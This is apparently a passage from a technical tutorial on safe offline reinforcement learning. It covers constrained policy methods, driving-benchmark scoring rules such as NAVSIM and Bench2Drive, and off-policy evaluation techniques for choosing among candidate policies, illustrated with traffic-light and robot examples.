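**Lagrangian methods** enforce an average limit by changing the exchange rate until the policy meets it. With R(π) for the expected return and D(π) for the expected number of departures, they look for a policy that maximises

$$R(\pi)-c\,\left(D(\pi)-\kappa\right)$$

For a fixed c, this ranks policies exactly as the online score does, because cκ is the same for all of them. After measuring the departures, the method updates the rate, which the literature calls the multiplier:

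$$c\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;c+\eta\,(D(\pi)-\kappa)\right)$$

The number η sets the size of the change. The rate rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while it stays below.

For the HalfCheetah policies with a limit of 100, η = 0.02 and a starting rate of zero, Model 2 is best at first and exceeds the limit by 31, so the rate rises by 0.62 per round. After ten rounds it reaches 6.2, just above the rate of 6.1 at which Models 2 and 3 are equal. Model 3 is then best and is 41 below the limit, so the rate falls by 0.82 to 5.4, and Model 2 is best again. The process keeps switching between these two models, picking Model 2 in about 57% of the rounds and Model 3 in the rest, and never picks Model 6.

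An operator could use this alternation directly, picking Model 2 or Model 3 at random before each episode with those probabilities. This gives an average of 100 departures and a return of about 8,543, which is 93 more than Model 6 earns. But more than half of the episodes would have around 131 departures, so an operator who cares about each run rather than the long-run average might still prefer Model 6 if its counts stay close to 100.

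In training, the policy changes gradually between updates, and the same back-and-forth can make it alternate between risky and overcautious behaviour. The Lagrangian methods that Liu and colleagues use reduce this alternation with a PID controller, which responds to the current excess and its rate of change, as well as to the accumulated excess that the simple update tracks.

Liu and colleagues point out that a penalty rate fixed in advance often produces a policy that is too risky or too cautious, so adjusting the rate has an advantage. But the adjustment normally relies on live measurements of cost, and collecting those on a real road means letting an unfinished policy drive. With only recorded data, the method has to estimate the cost, and if the estimate is too low, the rate can fall when it should rise.

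### Checking each action before it happens

To prevent a particular accident, the builder needs a check on each action. The check can work without an expert if it can predict which actions are dangerous. It then carries out the safe action closest to the one the policy chose. This is again a projection, but onto a set of safe actions.

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) proposed a **safety layer** of this kind in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*. It watches a measured quantity q, such as how far the robot leans, which must stay below a limit C. From recorded steps, a network learns how strongly each joint's command affects the next value of q. The prediction is

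$$q(s')\approx q(s)+g(s)^{\top}a$$

where g(s) contains the learned effects. If the policy's action would exceed the limit, the layer makes the smallest change that prevents it:

$$a=\pi(s)-\max\left(0,\frac{q(s)+g(s)^{\top}\pi(s)-C}{g(s)^{\top}g(s)}\right)g(s)$$

Suppose the lean is 0.9, the limit is 1, and each unit of knee command adds 0.4 to the lean. The policy's command of 0.8 would bring the lean to 0.9 + 0.32, or 1.22. The layer reduces the command to 0.25, which brings the lean to 1.

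This takes very little computation, and the builder needs no equations of motion. But someone has to choose the quantity and its limit, and the linear prediction has to be accurate. The formula also assumes that at most one limit needs a correction at a time. When no safe action exists, it gives a command that the robot can't carry out. If the lean is already 1.5, the formula gives −1.25, but the lowest command the robot can carry out is −1. The builder can raise the command to −1, but that still leaves the lean at 1.1.

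A check that looks only one step ahead may also intervene too late. A car that travels at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop. At 8 metres from the fallen scooter, the car is safe for the next tenth of a second, but braking can no longer prevent the collision.

**Control barrier functions**, a method from control engineering, deal with this by measuring the remaining room to avoid a violation. For the car, a suitable function is the distance d to the scooter minus the stopping distance at speed v:

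$$h=d-\frac{v^2}{2\times 5}$$

At 12 metres, h is 2 and the car can still stop. At 8 metres, h is −2. The controller allows only actions that keep h from falling too quickly, for example

$$h(s')\ge(1-\rho)\,h(s),\qquad 0<\rho\le 1$$

so h can approach zero but never go below it. With ρ = 0.2 and decisions every tenth of a second, a car 12 metres away must keep h at 1.6 or more at the next step. Coasting would reduce it to 1.0. If the policy wants to coast, the controller therefore brakes at about 3 metres per second squared, the gentlest braking that meets the condition.

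The method needs a model of how the system moves and a function h that is valid for it, meaning that every state with h of at least zero has an allowed action that keeps h at least zero. Such a function is easy to write for a car on a straight road, but much harder for a running robot whose feet keep touching and leaving the ground. If the model is right and the system starts in a safe state, a safe action always exists. If an icy patch or a wrong model takes the system out of the safe states, the condition may be impossible to meet. A common solution is to allow violations but penalise them heavily, which turns the hard constraint back into a soft one.

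Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) try to learn the safe region from records in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. Their method, FISOR, estimates for each state the worst violation that would still occur if the policy did its best to avoid one:

$$V(s)=\min_\pi\max_{t\ge 0}\,v(s_t),\qquad s_0=s$$

Here v is positive when a state breaks the limit. A state is feasible if V(s) is zero or less. The car at 8 metres is in an infeasible state even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

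FISOR trains its policy to imitate recorded actions, weighting some more heavily than others. In feasible states, it gives more weight to actions that earn more reward among those that keep the system feasible. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and gives more weight to actions that make the worst violation smaller. The policy therefore also learns what to do when no safe action exists. In the car example, it would brake as hard as the best recorded drivers did.

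FISOR doesn't need equations of motion, but it does need records that show which states broke the limit and include enough examples of escaping from danger. Zheng and colleagues report that, of the methods they compared, only FISOR stayed within the safety limit on every task. FISOR is designed for a constraint that allows no violations, but the limit in those tests was a low average cost above zero, so the results show only that violations were rare on average.

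### Passing a limit before comparing reward

The tasks in that comparison came from DSRL, a collection of datasets that Liu and colleagues built to test safe offline learning. It contains more than 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 simulated tasks, including keeping a robot under a speed limit and driving a car in traffic. Every step has a cost as well as a reward.

The benchmark does not subtract cost from reward. It divides a policy's average total cost by the limit κ, and calls the policy safe only if this normalised cost is below 1. Among safe policies, the one with the highest reward is best. A policy with a cost of 0.2 gets no credit over one with 0.9, and no reward can compensate for a cost of 1.1. (Model 6, with exactly 100 departures, would need a limit of 101 to pass this rule.)

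Liu and colleagues compared seven methods, including two that are plain imitation: one copies all the recorded actions, and the other copies only those from episodes that stayed within the limit. The table gives the averages for the three groups of tasks, with reward scaled so that 0 and 1 are roughly the worst and best returns on record.

| Tasks | All data: reward | All data: cost | Safe data: reward | Safe data: cost |
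|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGymnasium (21) | 0.46 | 3.03 | 0.34 | 0.75 |
| BulletSafetyGym (8) | 0.64 | 3.36 | 0.52 | 0.82 |
| MetaDrive driving (9) | 0.42 | 2.06 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

Imitating only the safe episodes produces a safe policy on 31 of the 38 tasks, compared with 7 when imitating all the data. The loss of reward varies by task. On the HalfCheetah task with a speed limit, reward falls from 0.97 to 0.88 and cost from 13.1 to 0.54. In the driving tasks, reward falls by more than half.

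The more elaborate methods were often less safe. One that combines a Lagrangian multiplier with offline Q-learning passed on 8 tasks, and its cost on HalfCheetah was 18 times the limit. Another Lagrangian method passed on all nine driving tasks, but its average reward was 0.02 because its cars made little progress. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of estimating cost from recorded data. Even a small error in estimated cost can put a policy over the limit, whereas a similar error in reward rarely matters much. The strongest alternative to imitating safe episodes was the Constrained Decision Transformer, a sequence model that takes the desired cost limit as an input. It usually earned more reward than imitation did but passed on only 21 tasks.

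These results may overstate how well all the methods perform, because Liu and colleagues tuned the settings by running policies in the simulators, which a builder with only recorded data couldn't do. The records also have to label danger correctly. When the researchers relabelled up to 10% of the dangerous episodes as safe and highly rewarding, some methods became much less safe and also earned less reward.

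A strict threshold can give too much weight to noise. On one task in which a simulated robot drives in circles, imitating the safe episodes had a cost of 0.99 and a reward of 0.48, while the Constrained Decision Transformer had a cost of 1.05 and a reward of 0.64. A strict threshold ranks imitation higher, even though the two costs differ by only 0.06 and the cost of imitation had a standard deviation of 0.35. A builder could instead require the upper end of a confidence interval for the cost to be below the limit, which would make a policy less likely to pass by luck.

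Averaging over tasks can also hide a failure. In the preprint, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) averaged over three of the driving tasks, and imitating safe episodes gave an average cost of 1.2, which is unsafe. In the journal version, the average over all nine tasks is 0.58, which is safe. The cost on the worst task is 3.25 in both versions, and someone deploying a policy on that road needs that figure rather than the average.

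### Multiplying by safety gates

*NAVSIM* (2024), a benchmark for self-driving programs, multiplies instead of subtracting. A program sees a recorded moment of city traffic and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simulator moves the car along that path while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score for the scene is

$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\text{TTC}+5\,\text{EP}+2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

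NC is 1 if the car causes no collision, and DAC is 1 if it stays on the drivable area. If either is 0, the whole score is 0. The fraction is a weighted average of three other scores. TTC measures whether the car avoids coming dangerously close to a collision, EP how far it gets relative to an estimate of the farthest it could safely go, and C how comfortable the ride is. Since the other cars can't react, the benchmark ignores some collisions that aren't the program's fault, such as when another car hits the program's car while it is stationary.

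A comfortable path that keeps its distance and makes 80% of the possible progress scores (5 + 4 + 2)/12, or 0.92. If the same path takes one wheel onto the pavement, it scores zero. If the score subtracted a penalty instead, its designer would have to find one large enough to cancel any amount of progress.

Multiplying would make little difference for the HalfCheetah policies. Dividing the return by 8,500 and multiplying by the share of steps without a departure gives 0.92 for Model 3, 0.90 for Model 4 and 0.89 for Model 2, the same order as the online score. A true gate that closed at a single departure would be useless here, because even Model 4 averages 49 departures per episode and would almost always score zero. Gates suit events that a good policy nearly always avoids, such as a fall.

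A gate is strict only within one scene, because the benchmark averages scores over thousands of scenes. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 93.8 out of 100 for its driving model, compared with 94.8 for the human driver. The model scored zero in 237 of the 12,146 test scenes, or about 2%, while the human had a perfect record on both gates. To reach 93.8 overall, the model must have averaged about 95.7 in the other scenes, which is above the human's score. If it had only matched the human's 94.8 there, its total would be about 93.0. Smoother or faster driving in ordinary scenes therefore recovers nearly half of the points lost to collisions and other failures, much as return can make up for departures in the online score. Anyone using a score of this type should report the share of zero scores next to the average.

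The formula also scores only what its terms cover. It has no term for traffic lights, although Zhang, Wang and colleagues counted traffic lights or signs in 65% of the test scenes (*Plug-and-Play Traffic Element Awareness for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Running a red light therefore carries no penalty unless it leads to a collision or affects one of the other terms.

### Rules that the human driver also broke

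*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) introduced a second version of the benchmark with four gates. Besides collisions and the drivable area, they cover driving in the legal direction and obeying traffic lights. The weighted average now has five parts, for progress, time to collision, lane keeping and two kinds of comfort:

$$\text{EPDMS}=\prod_{m\in\text{gates}}f_m\;\times\;\frac{5f_{\text{EP}}+5f_{\text{TTC}}+2f_{\text{LK}}+2f_{\text{HC}}+2f_{\text{EC}}}{16}$$

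Each f is the program's score on that measure, unless the human driver scored zero on it in the same scene, in which case f is 1.

This human filter exists because good drivers sometimes have to break a rule. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the human driver crosses into the oncoming lane to pass it. Program A does the same and makes 90% of the possible progress, while Program B waits behind the van and makes 10%. Both do well on everything else.

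| Program | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| A, passes the van | 0 | 0.97 |
| B, waits | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Without the filter, driving in the wrong direction sets A's score to zero. The filter cancels A's penalties for direction and lane keeping because the human also violated those rules, so A gets the higher score.

The filter checks only whether the human broke the same rule. If A passed the van and then stayed in the oncoming lane, it would get the same waiver as long as it didn't come close to hitting anyone. The program's penalty is also waived if a careless human drifts across the line for no reason. If the human had waited behind the van, a program that passed it safely would score zero. These problems again come from an imperfect expert, but here they affect only particular rules.

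The online score would not need such a filter, because an action that matches the expert's is never a departure. The filter becomes useful when the builder adds firm limits that don't depend on the expert. At the junction, for example, a rule might require every green light to last at least ten seconds. If the engineer would cut one short to let an ambulance through, the program should be allowed to do so too. She could avoid the weakness in the driving benchmark by waiving the rule only for the step at which she would break it herself.

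For a set of difficult scenes, the benchmark adds a second stage. It tests the program again from several artificial views near the end of its planned path, giving more weight to views closer to that endpoint. *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains that the final score is the product of the two stage scores. If a program scores 0.9 on the original scene and averages 0.5 on the follow-up views, it gets 0.45. A plan that looks good for four seconds therefore loses much of its score if it leaves the car in a position from which the program drives badly. The final score does not by itself show how well the program would drive in a live environment.

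Small changes to a filter can also affect comparisons between systems. *DriveFuture* (2026) separates scores from before and after a correction to the human filter on the official leaderboard, because the same driving can score differently under the two versions.

Such a difference might explain an odd result in *PlanWAM*. On the second version of the benchmark, Xu and colleagues list 90.9 for their model and 90.3 for the human driver, but by the published formula the human should score at least 94.4, well ahead of the model. The human's average scores on the five weighted parts are 87.4 for progress, 100 for time to collision, 100 for lane keeping, and 98.1 and 90.1 for comfort, which the formula combines into 94.6. The human falls below 100 on only one gate, driving direction, at 99.8. This could lower the total by at most about 0.2, and the filter can only raise it.

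## Estimating the score before deployment

Limits and overrides reduce the harm a bad policy can do, but they don't help the engineer choose among five candidates. She needs to estimate each policy's online score from records alone, before any of them controls the junction.

The records contain neither a new program's return nor its penalty. The recorded return was achieved by whoever controlled the traffic lights at the time, and a new program would lead to different queues.

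The score counts departures in the states the program reaches, so comparing its choices with the engineer's in her recorded states can undercount them. Suppose the program disagrees with her in 20 of 1,000 recorded states. In live use, each disagreement leads to ten more steps with longer queues than she ever allowed, and the program departs from what she would choose in half of those steps. This adds 100 departures to the original 20, so the live count is about 120, six times the count from the records.

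### Choosing by λ or by Q-value

The results of Li and colleagues show why choosing by λ, the strength of conservatism in training, doesn't work, even though it would take the least effort. The table lists the online score for each λ, followed by the scores from two simple selection rules.

| | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Traffic lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 0.47 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
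| λ = 1 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| λ = 5 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| λ = 10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.78 |
| λ = 100 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Highest Q-value | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Random choice | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

The best λ is 5 for HalfCheetah and Hopper, 1 for Walker2d and 100 for the traffic lights. Some conservatism is better than none, since λ = 0 gives the lowest score on every task. With hindsight, λ = 1 would have been a safe default, because its score is never more than 0.05 below the best, but four tasks are too few to show that this would hold on others. On Walker2d the score is 0.24 at λ = 5 but 0.70 and 0.64 at the settings on either side, so chance in training may matter as much as λ.

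Another common rule is to deploy the policy whose own Q-function predicts the highest value. This rule selects the best policy only on Hopper. It does worse than a random choice on HalfCheetah, where it selects Model 1, the worst of the five, and on Walker2d, where its score is close to those of the two worst policies.

One likely reason is that a higher λ lowers the Q-value estimates by design, so comparing them across settings of λ partly compares how pessimistic the settings are. Even accurate Q-values wouldn't be enough to estimate the score, because they predict return but not the penalty for departing from expert behaviour.

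A related rule seems to have worked for holding buses back. *From Observation to Intervention* tracks the critic's value during training and uses it to choose the training settings. It reports that this identifies good policies using only historical data. The evidence comes from a single bus route in Chengdu, where the aim was only to earn a high reward and there was no expert to agree with.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

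A policy can perform well even when its Q-values have nothing to do with the real task. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Li, Misra and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies with five offline methods. For many of these policies, they deliberately replaced the true rewards in the data with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1. On several Hopper datasets, policies trained on these wrong rewards did better than the policies that had collected the data, and in a few cases better than policies trained on the true reward.

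The explanation lies in how the records end. A run of the hopping robot stops when it falls, so the records show nothing that happens after a fall. A pessimistic method assumes the worst about anything the records don't cover, so it learns to stay upright under any reward. (For this test, the researchers removed the final step of each fall from the records. Otherwise, with a negated reward, falling would have been an attractive way to stop losing points.)

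The effect depends on the records. On HalfCheetah, where every run lasts 1,000 steps, policies trained on wrong rewards were in most cases no better than the policies that had collected the records. Wrong rewards also did more harm when the records came from a varied mix of policies, because a policy can then stay within the records in many ways, only some of which are good. CQL, the method used to train all five of the engineer's candidates, was among the less robust methods, and with wrong rewards it failed almost completely on Walker2d.

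No single λ works best for every task, partly because raising λ keeps a policy closer to the records. That works well for the traffic lights, where most recorded actions are the expert's own, but less well for HalfCheetah, where the records include the expert program's early attempts.

Li, Misra and colleagues suggest measuring how strongly a dataset favours good behaviour by training policies on wrong rewards and checking their true return. An engineer with only records can't do this, because it requires running the policies.

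### One reward for both parts

**Off-policy evaluation**, which estimates a policy's performance from another policy's records, offers more careful methods. To apply them to the online score, the builder combines reward and penalty into a single reward for each step:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\alpha_1\,r(s,a)-\alpha_2\,\mathbf{1}\{a\neq\pi^{E}(s)\}$$

The expected sum of this reward over an episode is the online score. For continuous actions, the penalty again applies only outside the tolerance.

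To calculate the score, the builder needs both the expert's action and the action actually taken at every recorded state. If the expert is a program, the builder can run it on those states. A human expert would have to label them, and even at a tenth of a second per label, 500,000 labels would take about 14 hours.

The builder can also estimate the return and the number of departures separately, running the same method once for each, and then try several exchange rates between them without redoing the estimates.

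### Importance sampling

The oldest approach looks for records in which the logger, meaning whoever or whatever chose the recorded actions, happened to do what the new policy would have done. **Importance sampling** gives each record a weight that corrects for how likely such a match was:

$$\hat S=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\tilde r(s_t,a_t)$$

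Here n is the number of recorded episodes, and b(a | s) is the probability that the logger takes action a in state s. For a program that always chooses the same phase in a given state, π(a | s) is 1 for that phase and 0 for the others. If the recorded phase differs from the program's choice at even one step, the whole episode therefore gets a weight of zero.

Suppose the junction has four phases, and the logger follows the engineer's choice 80% of the time and otherwise picks one of the four at random. Li and colleagues collected their traffic records this way, though they don't state the number of phases. The logger then takes the engineer's action with probability 0.8 + 0.2/4, or 0.85, and each of the others with probability 0.05. A program that always agrees with the engineer matches a 10-step record with probability 0.85¹⁰, or about 20%. Each departure replaces one factor of 0.85 with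 0.05, which makes a match 17 times less likely.

| Departures in 10 steps | Share of records that match | Matches among 50,000 records | Weight of each match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 9,844 | 5.1 |
| 1 | 1.2% | 579 | 86 |
| 2 | 0.07% | 34 | 1,468 |
| 3 | 0.004% | 2 | 24,955 |

The estimate is therefore least reliable for the programs that depart most from expert behaviour, which the engineer has most reason to check. For a program with three departures, the estimate is based on about two records.

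Matches are much rarer for longer episodes. Even a program that always agrees matches only about 9 in 100 million records of 100 steps. In the traffic task, Model 1 departed from the expert 1,641 times per episode, so an episode must have at least that many decisions. The 500,000 samples therefore make up at most about 300 episodes, and each has a chance of less than 1 in 10¹¹⁵ of matching an always-agreeing program at every step.

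**Weighted importance sampling** divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n. Suppose there are 100 ten-step records, the program always agrees with the engineer, and every matching record has a weight of 5.08 and a score of 8. About 20 records should match. If only 15 do, the plain estimate is 15 × 5.08 × 8/100, or 6.1. If 25 do, it is 10.2. The weighted estimate is 8 in both cases because it averages only over the matches. It has a small bias when there are few records and is undefined when none match.

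Other versions avoid multiplying over the whole episode. One weights each step's reward only by the actions up to that step, since later actions can't affect it. Another uses the ratio between how often the policy and the logger visit each state and action (their occupancy measures). This removes the long product, but the builder has to estimate the ratio from the same records.

All versions need some randomness in the records. If the engineer controlled the lights herself and always chose the same phase in the same situation, the records contain no departures, so they give no information about what follows one. For robots, the method needs policies that draw their commands from a distribution, such as a Gaussian, because a policy's command would almost never match a recorded one exactly.

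### Fitted Q-evaluation

**Fitted Q-evaluation** doesn't need complete matches, because it learns from one step at a time. It takes the recorded steps and the policy under test, and trains a Q-function for that policy. At each round, it moves the estimate of Q(s, a) towards

$$\tilde r(s,a)+\gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

This is the Q-learning target with the policy's own action in place of the best available one. Once the estimates settle, the builder averages Q(s, π(s)) over the recorded starting states to get the predicted score.

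The method can join parts of different records. If one record shows how a queue builds up and another shows how a similar queue clears, it can estimate the value of a program that would do both.

The estimate typically fails through the same extrapolation error that affects training. Suppose the program reaches a long queue and chooses a phase that nobody tried there. The true value is 10, but the network estimates 20. If γ is 0.99, the estimate one step earlier is too high by 0.99 × 10, or 9.9, and the estimate a hundred steps earlier is still too high by 3.7. Evaluation doesn't search for the best action, so it doesn't itself select overrated actions, but the problem returns if training has already drawn the policy towards them.

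The discount factor is another source of error. The online score weights all steps equally, but an estimate with γ = 0.99 gives the first 100 steps of a 1,000-step episode 63% of the total weight. A departure at step 500 counts less than 1% as much as one at the start, so a car that begins to drift off its line after a minute would barely change the estimate. A γ closer to 1 reduces this distortion but lets errors spread over more steps.

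### Correcting a prediction with recorded outcomes

**Doubly robust estimation** combines predicted values with importance weights. Alves, Laurentino and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision-support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments*, use it for one-step decisions, such as which version of an offer to show a customer. The estimate starts with the predicted outcome of the policy's action. Where the recorded action matches the policy's, the method adds the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes, divided by the probability of that action.

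Suppose a program would choose a phase that the logger picks 5% of the time. The true result of that choice is 8, but the model predicts 10. About five of 100 records should match the program's choice.

| Matching records | Weights only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 7 | 11.2 | 7.2 |

The combined estimate varies much less because the weights apply only to the prediction's error of 2, not the whole value of 8. With enough data, it is right if either the predictions or the logger's probabilities are right. In a long episode, however, the corrections again contain products of many ratios, so one rare match can outweigh everything else.

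### Learned simulators

The builder can also train a model of the junction. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) explains that this type of method estimates from the records how states change and what rewards follow, then simulates the policy. In robotics, such a model is often called a **world model**. The builder starts the model in a recorded state. The policy then chooses an action and the model predicts the next state, and these two steps repeat until the episode ends. The estimate is the average score over many simulated episodes.

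This lets the builder watch a whole episode and measure things that the reward leaves out, such as the longest wait on the side street. But small errors can build up. If the model lets 0.1 vehicles too many through at each step, no single prediction looks wrong, but after 100 steps the predicted queue is ten vehicles too short. A policy that leads the model into unfamiliar states may also score well only because the model is wrong there.

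The simulation also needs a way to determine what the engineer would do when a simulated queue becomes longer than any in the records. She can say what she would do in a sample of simulated states. A model of her behaviour could predict her choices in every simulated state, but it would be least reliable for these longer queues.

Learning an accurate model can be hard. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *NeoRL*, tested offline methods on 52 tasks, including robot control, stock trading and managing energy storage in buildings. Two methods that train policies inside a learned model did poorly on a simulated industrial plant with a lot of random variation. One of them did worse overall with 10,000 recorded episodes than with 1,000. These results concern training, but an evaluation would rely on the same kind of model.

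Some newer methods generate longer stretches of behaviour instead of single steps. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates them with a diffusion model, the kind of network used in many image generators, and joins them into full episodes. This may limit the build-up of errors, but the generated stretches are still only as reliable as the records the model learned from.

### How often do estimates pick the right policy?

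Estimates can be far from the true scores and still rank the policies correctly. If all five candidates' estimates are 0.2 too high, the engineer still installs the best one. *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), known as DOPE, therefore tests estimators on choosing policies as well as on accuracy. One of its measures is **regret@k**, which *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines as the gap in value between the best policy overall and the best of the k policies the estimator ranks highest.

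If an estimator ranked Model 1 first and Model 4 second on HalfCheetah, its regret@1 would be 0.92 − 0.47, or 0.45. Its regret@2 would be only 0.02, because Model 4 scores 0.90. An engineer who can try two policies live can therefore rely on a much less accurate estimate than an engineer who can try only one.

The choice of candidate policies affects how hard the test is. According to *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023), DOPE takes its policies from different stages of one training run. A half-trained policy and a fully trained one are probably easier to tell apart than Models 2, 3 and 4 on HalfCheetah, which all score between 0.90 and 0.92. *STITCH-OPE* likewise compares ten policies of varying ability for each task.

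Qin and colleagues ran a more realistic test. Their records came from policies that mostly repeated the same actions, as a working system would. They trained candidates with different methods, settings and random seeds, and ran each one for 1,000 live episodes to measure its performance. They then chose among the candidates again using only a separate set of records, once with fitted Q-evaluation and once with weighted importance sampling. The table gives average ranks among ten competitors, where 1 is best.

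| | Chosen by live testing | Chosen by fitted Q-evaluation | Chosen by weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 2.19 | 4.35 | 4.60 |
| Imitation of the records | 5.04 | 3.33 | 3.77 |
| Existing policy | 4.88 | 3.33 | 3.69 |

CQL produced the best policies, but selecting policies by their offline estimates often missed them. The existing policy needed no selection and never changed, so its rank improved from 4.88 to 3.33 only because the others fell. On average, an operator relying on these estimates would have done better to keep the existing policy. Qin and colleagues found that both estimators sometimes gave high values to policies that performed very badly.

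More recent results for one-step decisions are mixed. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) studies how to choose a rule for giving a treatment to a limited number of people. Estimates based on predicted outcomes picked the best rule more often than importance weights did, regardless of how the researchers had collected the records. But with seven rules to choose from, choosing by importance weights lost slightly less value on average, which can happen when a method's mistakes are more frequent but smaller.

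The set of competing rules mattered more than the method of collecting records. A more competitive set shrank the gap between the two kinds of estimate by a factor of 1.9 to 5.3. An estimator's success on one set of candidates is therefore weak evidence of how it will do on another. Alves and colleagues use offline estimates to find promising policies but don't expect the exact ranking to hold in live use, partly because their policies keep learning after deployment.

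### When the right estimate looks worse

The engineer could test several estimates on held-out records to see which to trust. Suppose she has two Q-functions for the same program and calculates the squared error between each one's predictions and the reward that followed plus its predicted value of the next state. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (van der Laan, Syrgkanis and Kallus, 2026) explains why choosing the Q-function with the smaller error can favour the wrong one.

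In an example episode with two steps and no discounting, the first step earns nothing, and traffic is then light or heavy with equal probability. The second step earns 20 in light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic, so the program's true value at the start is 10.

| | Value at the start | In light traffic | In heavy traffic | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct Q-function | 10 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
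| Wrong Q-function | 13 | 17 | 9 | 30.5 |

The correct Q-function predicts 10 at the start, but the next state is worth either 20 or 0, so its squared error there is always 100. It makes no error at the second step. The wrong Q-function understates the difference between light and heavy traffic, so it is off by only 4 at the start. Its smaller error at the start outweighs its errors at the second step, so its overall squared error is lower even though it overestimates the program's value by 30%.

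In general, the expected squared error is the sum of two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Q(s,a)-r-\gamma Q(s',\pi(s')))^2\right]=\text{(systematic error)}^2+\text{variance of the target}$$

The result is the sum of a systematic error and the variance of the target, each averaged over the records. The systematic error is the difference between Q(s, a) and the average target for that state and action. The correct Q-function has zero systematic error, but the variance remains and depends on the Q-function itself. More records don't remove the variance, because the result converges on the sum of both parts.

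The problem arises when outcomes are random, the records show only one outcome for each state and action, and the builder has no model of the environment. It does not arise for a simulated robot whose current state and command fully determine its next state. A simulator that can restart from the same state also solves it, because the builder can draw two independent outcomes and multiply their errors, which gives the squared systematic error on average. A real junction cannot be returned to the same state to draw a second outcome.

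Checking the candidate Q-functions against one another partly avoids this problem. *Model Selection for Off-policy Evaluation* (2025) introduced the *LSTD-Tournament*, which does this, as does a newer method by van der Laan and colleagues. The newer method multiplies each error by the difference between two candidates' predictions instead of squaring it, so random variation cancels out on average. In the example, the average product is 0 for the correct Q-function and 22.5 for the wrong one. The full method also subtracts a penalty that depends on the size of the difference, and it picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case result.

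In experiments, the new method was often more accurate than LSTD-Tournament on Hopper and about equally accurate on another benchmark. Its guarantees assume that the policy visits only states and actions that the records cover. They also require either a further condition on how the environment and the records interact or a good estimate of the occupancy ratio. If the program creates a queue that no record contains, comparing Q-functions on those records cannot show what happens next.

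### Does staying close to the human path predict good driving?

Because of these difficulties, an engineer may fall back on the simplest measure, which counts the policy's disagreements with the expert on recorded states. Research on self-driving cars has long used a similar measure, the distance between a program's planned path and the path a human driver took. Such a measure is useful here only if it predicts how well the program drives once its actions affect the situations it faces next.

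*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses published results to address the question in its title. Its measure of closed-loop driving comes from Bench2Drive, a simulated test with 220 short routes on which other road users react to the car. The Bench2Drive driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each offence, so a car that finishes a route but runs one red light scores 70.

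They ranked seven systems by distance from the human path and by driving score, then compared the rankings with Spearman's ρ, which is 1 if the rankings are the same and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If staying close to the human path were a good predictor of driving score, ρ would be near −1, because systems with smaller distances would have higher scores. They report −0.36, which could easily be chance (p = 0.43), and the figures in their table give a still weaker −0.14. With only seven systems, though, ρ would have to be about −0.79 or stronger to be statistically significant, so a moderate relationship remains possible.

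The NAVSIM score, based on a four-second simulation of each planned path, correlated much better with the driving score (0.90 across eight systems, p = 0.002).

| System | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress | Bench2Drive driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
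| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |

The two correlations come from different sets of systems and different versions of the driving test, so they aren't directly comparable. Only UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt appear in both. Among these, the closer a system stayed to the human path, the worse it drove, while the order of their NAVSIM scores matched the order of their driving performance.

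SafeDrive is the clearest exception, falling from third on NAVSIM to fifth in live simulation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. SafeDrive has the best results of the eight for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, but Bench2Drive can penalise slow driving. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because the version of Bench2Drive they used for these eight systems reports slow driving separately from the driving score. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than VADv2 and Hydra-NeXt, the two systems that overtake it.

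Small delays could still have effects that don't appear within four seconds. Wang and colleagues describe a car that drives slightly too slowly, misses a green light, waits through the red phase and eventually runs out of time. They call this a snowball effect and present it as a possible mechanism, since published scores alone can't confirm it.

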